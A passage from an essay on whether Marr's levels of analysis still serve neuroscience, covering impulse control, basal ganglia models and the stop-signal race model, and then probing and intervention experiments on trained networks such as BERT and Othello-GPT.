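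Edelman proposes that vision extracts affordances, Gibson's term for the actions that surroundings make possible for a particular animal. He suggests that the visual system does this by comparing what the animal sees with what it has seen before. A person with two working hands can grasp a mug with a handle in at least two ways, and Edelman thinks this affects how the mug looks. Like Glennerster and Stazicker, he keeps representations but rejects a single description that serves every purpose. His fly swat example is a problem for Poggio's account as a general theory of vision, because a signature discards position. But Poggio's calculation is about the ventral stream and recognition, and other signals in the brain could preserve position.

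### Deep learning as a distraction

Poggio listed deep learning networks among the approaches he thought irrelevant to learning in the brain, calling them "likely to be just a distraction despite their current popularity". He gave the same reasons Marr had given against neural network theories in 1975. Marr thought the main unanswered question was which functions a brain needs to carry out, and why. Without an answer, he considered a network theory worthless unless it was closely tied to known anatomy and physiology and made unexpected, testable predictions.

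Poggio's report is dated 31 May 2012. That autumn, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep convolutional network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Most researchers in computer vision soon adopted networks of this type.

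Poggio's remark was badly wrong as a forecast about technology. It also fits poorly with the rest of his paper, because these networks are the clearest case of machines that learn to recognise objects without anyone knowing which algorithm they use. However, the networks did not use his recipe for learning from few examples. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained their network on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, plus shifted and mirrored copies. It learned to tolerate changes of position partly by seeing more positions, and Poggio had hoped that a good representation would make those extra examples unnecessary.

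His doubts about explanation have held up better. Deep networks partly meet Marr's demand for testable predictions, since *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* (2021) cites evidence that they predict neural and behavioural data better than earlier approaches did. But we can have a network that recognises dogs without knowing which functions its layers carry out, or why those functions are needed. Poggio later worked on this problem, and in 2017 he and several colleagues published a mathematical account of when deep networks need far fewer units than shallow ones.

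### Are the levels still useful?

The success of deep learning also changed what some neuroscientists thought of Marr's levels. In September 2019, at a symposium in Cambridge on Marr's legacy, Máté Lengyel of the University of Cambridge defended the levels in a debate with Jonathan Pillow of Princeton University. The *Journal of Physiology* published both sides in 2024. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, Lengyel (2024) still considers them valuable nearly 40 years after Marr's book. Mueller and Palmer, in *TOWARDS A COMPUTATIONAL MODEL OF REALITY*, describe Lengyel's approach as pluralistic and building on Marr's original insight.

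Pillow (2024), in *Cross Talk opposing view*, writes that he used to revere Marr's levels and teach them in summer courses. He wants neuroscientists to stop treating them as the default framework, but not to discard them. He mainly objects that Marr favoured the computational level and told researchers to start there. Pillow accepts that this works for simple problems, such as telling where a sound comes from. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain measures this time difference with delay lines. If the sound reaches the left ear 0.3 milliseconds earlier, a cell whose path from the left ear is 0.3 milliseconds slower than its path from the right will receive both signals together and fire. Physiologists found evidence of such circuits only decades later.

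Pillow thinks that starting from the computation has mostly failed for harder problems. Even defining object recognition precisely is difficult, and he calls Marr's zero-crossings and 2.5D sketch dead ends for computer vision. Programs that learn from large datasets overtook them. Neuroscientists also made important discoveries by looking at the brain first. For instance, nobody predicted from theory that some cells in a rat's brain would fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves around.

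Pillow also objects to keeping the levels apart. In a digital computer, one can state the problem of sorting a list, choose among several algorithms and run any of them on many kinds of hardware. But in a neural network, the arrangement of the connections and the rule for changing them largely determine what the network can compute. Pillow and Poggio both want researchers to study the levels together.

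His remaining complaint is that research does not fit neatly into the levels. He gives the example of recurrent neural networks, which many neuroscientists use as models of the brain and which one could assign to any of the three levels. He adds that other theorists have proposed from two to seven levels. He counts seven in Poggio's scheme, though Poggio himself lists five.

The failure of the 2.5D sketch in computer vision counts more against Marr's theory of vision than against his levels. Pillow's evidence about which level to start with is stronger. Poggio's argument about viewpoint began, as Marr recommended, by asking what makes recognition hard, but the networks that solved the problem in practice came from people who had mostly skipped that question. Their success is a good reason not to insist on starting with the computation, though it gives little reason to stop asking about it.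 The difficulty with recurrent networks disappears if the levels are kinds of question, because a researcher can then ask all three kinds about the same network.

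## Impulse control as a test of Marr's assumptions, 2015

Marr developed his theory for vision, and most experiments that bear on his assumptions also concern vision. In 2015 the philosopher Valerie Gray Hardcastle and the neuroscientist Kiah Hardcastle used impulse control as their example instead. A driver pulling away at a green light, for instance, may have to stop because a child runs into the road. The brain circuits that start and cancel such movements form loops, and their activity depends on what the person wants and expects. They also fail fairly often, which is why doctors are interested in them. If Marr's account of vision is a poor guide to the rest of the mind, studying impulse control is likely to show it.

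### What does not always drive cognition

In *Marr's Levels Revisited*, Hardcastle and Hardcastle (2015) based their argument on a population model of the circuits connecting the cortex with the striatum, a large structure deep in each half of the brain. A population model describes the activity of groups of cells rather than single ones. They observed that early cognitive science described how cognition would ideally work, while much computational neuroscience now studies how and why brains fall short of that ideal. They therefore wanted Marr's computational level to include how a system breaks down. They also concluded that feed-forward processing, cognition cut off from behavioural context, and representations "do not always drive cognition in the way that Marr originally assumed".

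The phrase "not always" leaves open that much of cognition may work as Marr thought, and "in the way" leaves open that representations drive the rest of it differently. Peebles and Cooper (2014), who edited the journal issue in which the paper appeared, left out "not always" when they summarised the claim in *Thirty years after Marr's Vision*. They report the Hardcastles as saying that cognition is not a feed-forward process, disconnected from behavioural context and driven by transforming representations. A single circuit could prove the qualified claim, because one counterexample is enough, but it could not prove the unqualified one. Peebles and Cooper add that the Hardcastles broadly supported Marr's approach and wanted to update it, with more interaction between the levels.

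Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, describe Marr's theory of vision as a linear chain of stages that allows feedback between neighbouring stages. This structure lets a theorist say what each stage computes. Cooper and Peebles doubt that higher mental abilities divide up so neatly, because working memory, attention and goals all affect one another. Impulse control is therefore a harder test of Marr's assumptions than vision is.

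### From the cortex to the striatum and back

Signals run from the cortex through the basal ganglia to the thalamus, and back to the cortex. They enter the basal ganglia at the striatum, pass through several smaller structures, and leave through output cells, which fire almost continuously and so inhibit the thalamus. Two pathways through the striatum have opposite effects on these output cells. In the direct pathway, striatal cells inhibit the output cells, which frees the thalamus and lets an action begin. In the indirect pathway, striatal cells inhibit a part of the globus pallidus that normally restrains the output cells, so the output cells fire more and suppress the action.

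Frank (2025) explains in *Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine* that the chemical messenger dopamine excites striatal cells in the direct pathway through their D1 receptors and inhibits those in the indirect pathway through their D2 receptors. On the classical account, more dopamine therefore means more movement. This fits Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine cells die and patients have trouble starting to move. It also fits a 2010 experiment in which Alexxai Kravitz and colleagues used light to activate one pathway at a time in mice. Activating the direct pathway made the mice move more, and activating the indirect pathway made them freeze.

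But both kinds of striatal cell are active when an animal moves, which a simple accelerator and brake would not explain. Frank favours models in which every possible action has its own D1 and D2 cells. The D1 cells add up the evidence for the action and the D2 cells the evidence against it. Suppressing one action can then make way for a better one. In a model that Anne Collins and Frank published in 2014, the strength of an action a is

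strength(a) = β₁G(a) − β₂N(a)

where G(a) is what the D1 cells have learned about its benefits, N(a) is what the D2 cells have learned about its costs, and β₁ and β₂ set how much each counts. Raising dopamine increases β₁ and reduces β₂.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that grabbing a cake now has a benefit of 6 and a cost of 5, while waiting for dinner has a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. If benefits and costs both have a weight of 1, grabbing scores 1 and waiting scores 2, so the person waits. If more dopamine raises the weight on benefits to 1.4 and lowers the weight on costs to 0.6, grabbing scores 8.4 − 3 = 5.4 and waiting scores 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6. The person now grabs the cake, although what they have learned about cakes and dinner hasn't changed.

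Drugs that imitate dopamine seem to make some people more impulsive. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease and reported in 2010 that 17 per cent of those taking such drugs had a disorder such as compulsive gambling or shopping, against 7 per cent of the others. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Impulsivity also involves more than an excess of drive. In *The neuroanatomical and neurochemical basis of apathy and impulsivity* (2018), Passamonti, Lansdall and Rowe note that people with frontotemporal degeneration, which damages the front and sides of the brain, are often both apathetic and impulsive. A single setting for drive could not be both too low and too high in the same patient. Passamonti and colleagues think several circuits and chemical systems contribute.

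### Measuring how long it takes to stop

Psychologists use the stop-signal task to study how people cancel movements. A person presses a left or right key to match an arrow on a screen. On about a quarter of the trials, a tone sounds shortly after the arrow appears, and the person tries not to press. Stopping is easy if the tone comes almost at once and nearly impossible if the finger is already moving. Researchers can't time a successful stop directly because it produces no movement.

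In 1984 Gordon Logan and William Cowan worked out how to estimate it. In their race model, the arrow starts a "go" process and the tone starts a "stop" process, and the person presses the key if the go process finishes first. If T is the time the go process takes, d is the delay between arrow and tone, and S is the time it takes to stop, then

P(press | tone at delay d) = P(T < d + S)

The experimenter chooses d and counts how often the person presses despite the tone. Trials without a tone show how T varies, so S is the only unknown.

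For example, suppose that someone fails to stop on half the trials when the tone comes 230 milliseconds after the arrow. On trials without a tone, half of this person's responses are faster than 450 milliseconds. The stop process must therefore finish 450 milliseconds after the arrow, so it takes 450 − 230 = 220 milliseconds. If the model is right, other delays should give about the same answer, as they do in these invented results:

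| Delay before the tone | Failed stops | Reaction time that the same share of ordinary responses beat | Estimated stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 15% | 370 ms | 220 ms |
| 230 ms | 50% | 450 ms | 220 ms |
| 300 ms | 80% | 520 ms | 220 ms |

Healthy young adults usually have stopping times of roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds. The model also predicts that presses made despite the tone will be faster, on average, than presses on ordinary trials, because only the quicker go processes finish before the stop process. Experiments mostly confirm this.

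The calculation assumes that the tone does not alter the go process before the race is over. Patrick Bissett and colleagues reported in 2021 that this assumption often fails when the tone comes very soon after the arrow. In those cases, people who press anyway do so more slowly than the model allows. People also respond more slowly throughout a session if they know that some trials will have a tone, so a go process measured in one setting may not apply in another.

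The basic race model has two streams of processing that run side by side, with no loop. But a brain has to connect them somewhere for the stop process to prevent anything. Jeffrey Schall's laboratory recorded cells in monkeys' frontal cortex whose firing rate climbs before an eye movement. When a monkey cancelled the movement, the firing rate began to fall shortly before the estimated stopping time ran out. Leanne Boucher, Schall and colleagues reproduced this in 2007 with a simulated stop unit that strongly inhibits a go unit, but only at the very end of the stopping time. For most of that time the two units do not affect each other, which is why a model with independent processes predicts behaviour so well.

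Robert Schmidt, Joshua Berke and colleagues found evidence of a similar race in the basal ganglia of rats in 2013. Cells in the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output cells, fired soon after a stop cue whether or not the rat stopped. The output cells responded to the cue only when the rat stopped. When it failed to stop, the inhibition that the striatum sends at the start of a movement had apparently reached the output cells first.

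On failed trials, the rat's subthalamic nucleus correctly signalled the stop cue, but the rat moved anyway because the signal arrived too late. This shows that a representation does not always drive behaviour. The signal probably does prevent the movement when it arrives in time, but the evidence comes from recordings and a simulation, since Schmidt and colleagues did not silence or activate the cells.

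### Different faults with the same symptom

The race model also helps with the Hardcastles' proposal to put breakdowns into Marr's top level. The person in the example fails to stop on half the trials when the tone comes after 230 milliseconds. Suppose a second person has the same ordinary reaction times but needs 290 milliseconds to stop. The stop process then finishes 520 milliseconds after the arrow, by which time the go process has won on 80 per cent of trials. A third person stops in 220 milliseconds but always presses 70 milliseconds sooner than the other two, and also fails on 80 per cent of trials.

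A description of the task alone, which is to press unless the tone sounds, does not distinguish the second person's failures from the third's. The two people differ at Marr's middle level, because one has a slow stop process and the other has a fast go process. This difference may matter for treatment. Children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder have longer estimated stopping times than other children on average, but the estimate can be misleading. If a person fails to notice one tone in ten, failures at the 230-millisecond delay rise from 50 to 55 per cent. The calculated stopping time is then about 10 milliseconds too long, which makes poor attention look like a slow stop process.

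The Hardcastles are right that a theory of impulse control has to explain failures, but much of the explanation seems to belong below the computational level. They have a better case that the computational level can specify what counts as a failure, because this depends on the situation. *The urge to decide and act* (Carland, Thura and Cisek, 2019) relates the speed of decisions and movements to the rate at which they bring rewards. Suppose a careful answer takes 2 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time, while a hasty one takes 1 second and is right 70 per cent of the time. If 3 seconds pass before the next question, careful answers bring 0.9/5 = 0.18 rewards a second and hasty ones bring 0.7/4 = 0.175. If only 1 second passes, careful answers bring 0.9/3 = 0.30 and hasty ones bring 0.7/2 = 0.35.

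The same haste is a mistake in one setting and the best policy in the other. Marr's top level can account for this because it includes the reason for a computation, but the theorist has to consider the animal's present circumstances as well as lasting facts such as the smoothness of surfaces. Carland and colleagues also review evidence that people and animals differ in their baseline urgency, as if it were a trait. Someone who seems impulsive in a laboratory may therefore have a normal ability to stop but a habit of hurrying.

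The basal ganglia seem to matter more in some situations than in others. According to Frank, the cortex can start an action without them when one action is already clearly favoured over the others. People with Parkinson's disease can often move normally when something they see compels the movement, but have trouble when they must start it themselves. In one experiment that Frank describes, silencing D1 or D2 cells disrupted animals' decisions when the animals had to accumulate evidence, but not when they could respond to what was directly in front of them. An experimenter who tested only the second case would have concluded that the cells had no role in choosing.

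### Does the loop contain values?

The loops between cortex and striatum may still rely on representations, and the obvious candidate is expected value, meaning how much good an action is likely to bring. Frank writes that during learning, D1 and D2 cells "come to represent the benefits and costs of alternative actions". In one of his examples, monkeys judged moving dots, as in the experiments on MT and LIP, but the correct answers earned different amounts of reward. The activity of cells in the striatum reflected both motion strength and reward size, and disturbing these cells changed the monkeys' choices.

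Decoding alone is weak evidence that cells represent the value of an action. An animal's estimate of that value changes slowly as it gains or loses rewards, and the firing of many cells also drifts slowly for unrelated reasons, so the two often correlate by chance. In 2018 Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein applied standard tests for value cells to recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, which were not choosing anything, and still identified many cells as representing the value of actions.

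Interventions give better evidence. In 2012, Lung-Hao Tai, Linda Wilbrecht and colleagues trained mice to choose between a left and a right port, one of which was more likely to give water. When they used light to briefly activate D1 cells on one side of the brain, the mice chose the port on the opposite side more often. Activating D2 cells had the reverse effect. The light had the most influence when recent rewards gave the mouse little reason to prefer either port, so it did not simply force a movement. This is what one would expect if the light added a fixed amount to the value of one action.

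An experiment by Eric Yttri and Joshua Dudman (2016), which Frank describes, distinguishes between two interpretations of D1 activity. If it means "go", activating D1 cells should make an animal faster. If it means that the animal's last action was worth doing, the effect should depend on that action. Yttri and Dudman activated the cells only after unusually fast movements, or only after unusually slow ones. Activating them after slow movements made animals slower. D2 cells had the opposite effect, so activating them after slow movements made animals faster. This supports the second interpretation, at least for learning. As in the MT experiments, the prediction about the direction of the change came from what the cells are supposed to represent.

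These cells also have the kind of history that Dretske required. Dopamine cells fire in a burst when a reward is better than expected and pause when it is worse. Their signal is roughly r − V, where r is the reward received and V the reward expected. A burst strengthens the connections of D1 cells that were just active, and a pause strengthens those of D2 cells. The D1 and D2 cells thus gain control over an action because of the rewards that followed it. They can also be wrong, for instance when the experimenter switches which port is better and the mouse keeps returning to the old one.

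The striatum could still store tendencies to act rather than values. A mouse might have a strong tendency to go left with no record of what it will get there. Psychologists test for this by making a reward unappealing. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make it ill after it eats that food somewhere else, and then return it to the lever without giving it any more food. The rat presses less if it is acting on the value of the food, but keeps pressing if it has formed a habit. In experiments from 2004 and 2005, Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine found that rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum still pressed less after long training, by which point healthy rats had formed a habit. Rats with damage to the inner part did not press less when the food lost its value.

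Habits may be the clearest support for the Hardcastles' qualified claim. An animal's behaviour can depend on what it expects to get, but after enough practice it may no longer do so. Both kinds of behaviour depend on loops through the striatum. A habit of pressing a lever for food still needs some internal state that responds to the lever, but no representation of the food's present value drives it.

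### The defence of three levels

Five of the eleven papers in Peebles and Cooper's issue, including the Hardcastles', came from a 2012 symposium in Sapporo, so the papers that defend Marr are partly contributions to the same discussion rather than replies. However, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, answer the Hardcastles by name. They group the Hardcastles with the philosopher John Bickle as people who play down the difference between algorithm and implementation, and so imply that an explanation needs only the details of the neurons. This seems a fair description of Bickle, who thinks molecular neuroscience can do without the two upper levels. It is harder to reconcile with the broad support for Marr that Peebles and Cooper found in the Hardcastles' paper.

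Bechtel and Shagrir's main argument is that how parts are organised explains something that a list of parts does not. Engineers and biologists look for patterns of organisation that do the same job whatever they are made of. One such pattern is a pair of units that inhibit each other. Suppose that Y is on whenever X is off, and that X is on when

input − 4Y > 1

with Y counting as 1 when on and 0 when off. At first the input is 0 and Y is on. Raising the input to 3 gives −1, so X stays off. Raising it to 6 gives 2, so X comes on and Y goes off. If the input now falls back to 3, the total is 3 − 0 = 3 and X stays on, until the input drops to 1. The same input of 3 therefore goes with two different states, depending on what happened before. Biologists have found this kind of switch in networks of genes, where it keeps a cell from slipping back to an earlier step, and the explanation is the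 same whether X and Y are genes or groups of nerve cells.

If Bechtel and Shagrir are right, theorists can keep Marr's middle level, the algorithmic one, but the loops in the basal ganglia are a reason to look for another kind of algorithm.

Bechtel and Shagrir's example of the top level is also a circuit that controls movement. To turn the eyes and hold them in place, the brain needs a position signal, but many of the commands it starts from specify velocity. Two small nuclei in the brainstem convert velocity into position. An eye that turns at 200 degrees a second for 0.05 seconds moves 200 × 0.05 = 10 degrees, and in general position is the integral of velocity over time. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that the cells compute an integral, rather than some other function, because this is how the position and velocity of the eye itself are related, which someone who looked only at the cells would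 miss.

The same circuit shows how a theory of normal function helps to explain a breakdown. Once the eyes have moved 10 degrees, the cells must keep signalling that position after the velocity command has ended, or the eyes will drift back. If the signal leaks away, the position after t seconds is roughly

10 × e^(−t/τ)

where τ is how well the circuit holds its signal. In a healthy brain τ is 20 seconds or more, so after one second the eyes are still at about 9.5 degrees. In monkeys with damage to the two nuclei it can fall to about 0.2 seconds, and the eyes are then back near the centre within a second. Anyone who calls this circuit a leaky integrator is using the computational level to describe what went wrong. It is therefore not obvious that the level needs redefining, as the Hardcastles proposed, although a theorist who never looked at damaged brains might not learn that the circuit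 could leak.

*Marr's Attacks* (Eliasmith and Kolbeck, 2015) argues that Marr did not treat his levels as independent. They think he wanted facts about the task and facts about nerve cells to constrain each other, and that he attacked both reductionism and vague theorising for that reason. Poggio remembered the emphasis differently. The paper's example is Spaun, a simulated brain with about 2.5 million model neurons that Eliasmith's group introduced in 2012. Spaun recognises handwritten digits, remembers lists and answers simple questions by writing with a simulated arm. A model of the basal ganglia chooses each step by comparing the current state of Spaun's simulated cortex with the conditions for each possible step. It then changes how information flows through the cortex, which produces a new state to compare.

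Spaun is a working counterexample to the idea that such loops make representations unnecessary. Its basal ganglia can select the right step only because patterns in its simulated cortex stand for digits, positions in a list and the current task. Spaun also depends on context throughout, since the same digit leads to different actions in different tasks. But Eliasmith's group designed these representations, so the model shows only that a brain could work this way.

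*Reinforcement learning with Marr* (2016) concludes that researchers should take inspiration from other levels instead of concentrating on how the levels constrain one another. In reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from rewards, theorists had algorithms first, and physiologists then found similar signals in the brain, such as the dopamine bursts.

Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, does not discuss the Hardcastles, but gives a different answer to their question about how brains break. He imagines a scanner that records the state of every neuron at every moment, and points out that its recordings would not show how to treat depression. Researchers also need a theory of the steps by which a person thinks. Love starts from such a theory and then relates it to both the brain and the purpose of the computation.

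Love's main example is SUSTAIN, a model that learns categories by grouping similar items into clusters and forming new clusters for surprising items. He and Todd Gureckis linked parts of the model to the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, and to the prefrontal cortex. When they reduced the model's ability to form new clusters, its performance on some tasks resembled that of people in whom these regions work less well. The model thus describes impaired brain function at Marr's middle level.

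Love and his colleagues then used the model to interpret brain scans of people learning a rule for sorting items into two groups, along with a few exceptions. On each trial, the model estimated how familiar the item should seem and how much the learner should correct afterwards. Activity in the medial temporal lobe followed the familiarity estimate when the item appeared and the correction estimate when people learned whether they had been right. A standard comparison of exceptions with ordinary items had found no significant difference.

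In another study, Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Love compared two theories that explained people's choices equally well. In one, people compare a new item with remembered examples, and in the other, they compare it with an average of each category. Brain activity matched the first theory better. Love suggests that work like this blurs Marr's levels so much that they may no longer be useful, though he accepts that they still help researchers state what they are trying to explain.

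The scans are better evidence about which theory to prefer than about what causes the choices, because a region whose activity tracks a quantity in the model may only receive a result computed elsewhere, as LIP may.

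## Probes and interventions in trained networks, 2016–2026

Researchers can read any activation in an artificial neural network, set it to an exact value, and run the network again on the same input. A brain scanner can't record every nerve cell, and no drug or laser can set a chosen cell to an exact value. Despite this greater access to artificial networks, early research on those that process language relied largely on decoding, which can mislead even when every activation is available.

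### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact about a network's input from the network's activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used simple probes in 2016 to compare the layers of image networks. To train a probe that recognises parts of speech, a researcher runs a network on thousands of sentences in which people have labelled the nouns, verbs and so on. The researcher records the activations for each word at one layer, then adjusts the probe's weights until its answers match the labels. The network's weights stay the same. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

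The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the list of activations for a word, A has a row of weights for each possible label, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting totals into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has one or more layers of hidden units between the activations and the totals.

A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about grammar. If the activations only identify each word, the probe could still learn from the labels that "table" is usually a noun and "eat" usually a verb. It would then label most words in new sentences correctly.

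Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. These labels follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

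selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved the probe's accuracy on parts of speech but made it much better at memorising random labels. With only 10 hidden units, the probe still scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

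Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to represent parts of speech better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer.

Other researchers agreed that probes need controls but disputed this control task, which gives each word a fixed random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is too unlike language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone, since the activations may already contain the information the task requires. *Information-Theoretic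 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the amount of information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. A complicated probe that memorises its answers scores poorly on this measure, even if it is accurate.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will restore an answer if copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control task therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control.

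A selective probe is good evidence that the activations contain the information but no evidence that the network uses it, as the idle unit in the earlier two-unit network shows.

### Removing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network uses a property by removing that property and measuring how much worse the network became at its task. They studied BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words and released in 2018. BERT has 768 activations for each word at each layer.

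The team first trained a linear probe for the property, then subtracted the part of the activations on which the probe relied. If the probe relies on a single direction w, the new activations are

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

where w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a noun gives the activations (3, 1), a verb gives (1, −1), and w is (1, 1). For the noun, w·h is 4 and w·w is 2, so we subtract 2 × (1, 1) and get (1, −1). For the verb, w·h is 0 and nothing changes. The two words now have the same activations, so no probe can tell them apart.

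In a real network, a new probe can usually still find the property in other directions after one removal. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the removal until a linear probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict the word from what was left. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the main comparison, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so it was right 94 per cent of the time before any removal.

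| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
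| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not make BERT's predictions any worse. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removal worsened predictions had a magnitude of only about 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

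That correlation is weaker evidence than the result for phrases. The losses in the table exactly follow the number of directions removed, so a property with many labels could seem important just because removing it took out more directions. Subtracting the loss caused by random removal raises the correlation to about 0.6, but six properties are too few to establish a relationship either way. Elazar and colleagues declined to rank the properties by importance.

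Another possibility is that BERT uses information about phrases at an earlier layer than the one altered. In a harder version, where BERT could not see the word, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did reduce accuracy. Later layers can also recover what an experimenter removes. With the word visible, removing the 12 parts of speech from any of the first seven layers made probes on later layers only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect, so later layers may rebuild the property from what remains.

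*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table and revised the results for grammar. With the original method, random removal harmed BERT's performance more than targeted removal did for two of the three properties. For the 45 parts of speech, BERT's accuracy was 5 per cent after random removal and 15 per cent after targeted removal. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses the property.

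Newer methods remove only one direction per label. One of them, mean projection, finds each direction by subtracting the average activations of all other words from the average for words with that label. With this method, accuracy fell to 79 per cent without grammatical relations, 65 per cent without the set of 45 parts of speech and 87 per cent without the set of 12. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94 per cent. BERT therefore seems to use this information, but removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points, rather than the 87 points found with the earlier method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries, so these remain an example of information that a probe can find but whose removal hardly affects accuracy.

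### A network trained on Othello moves

Grammar is an awkward test case because nobody knows exactly what a network would need to represent in order to predict words. The board game Othello is a simpler one. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which hold discs at the start. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, and whether a move is legal depends on the current colours.

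In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves, such as "C5, E6". It is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with eight layers and 512 activations per move at each layer. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which players can place discs. The team trained it only to predict the next move, and did not give it the rules, the layout of the board or the colours of the discs.

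Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of new positions, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check that it had not memorised the games, they trained another version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. A third version, trained on about 110,000 games by human experts, chose an illegal move 5 per cent of the time.

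The team then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 per cent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer of the network trained on random games, but 25 per cent in the untrained network. This difference makes it unlikely that the success came from the probe alone.

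### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used this information by editing its activations to represent a disc as the opposite colour. Suppose a row contains a black disc on A, white discs on B and C, and nothing on D. Black can play on D because the new disc would trap B and C. If C were black, a disc on D would trap nothing in that row. So if the network uses the represented board, making C black in its activations should remove D from the predicted moves, unless another line makes D legal.

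The team adjusted the activations x in small steps using

x′ = x − α (∂L/∂x)

where L measures how far the probe's answer is from the desired board, ∂L/∂x describes how L changes with each activation, and α sets the size of the step. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves that it included and legal moves that it missed. Without the change to its activations, the network made an average of 2.68 errors per position. With the change, it made 0.12. On boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

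Random damage to the activations would be very unlikely to make the network predict the legal moves of one particular imaginary board. The experimenters used the content of an internal state to predict how behaviour would change, as in experiments where an electrical current in area MT makes a monkey report the motion that the stimulated cells prefer.

The edits worked best when the team altered five layers in turn. After a change to one layer, the next could restore the disc's original colour because it could still read the unaltered activations for earlier moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that changing a single layer still had some effect. It compares the activations to scratch paper, where several layers gradually write the board and several layers read it. An experimenter may therefore be able to decode the board at one layer but need to alter several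 to control the network.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this result came from probing for disc colour. Linear probes identified about 75 per cent of squares correctly when classifying them as black, white or empty, but about 99.6 per cent when classifying discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

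The difference follows from simple arithmetic. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Both m and t are easy to read, but no weighted sum of them can separate the colours. The two black cases, (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to (0, 0), and so do the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any weighted sum therefore has the same total over both pairs, so it can't be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one.

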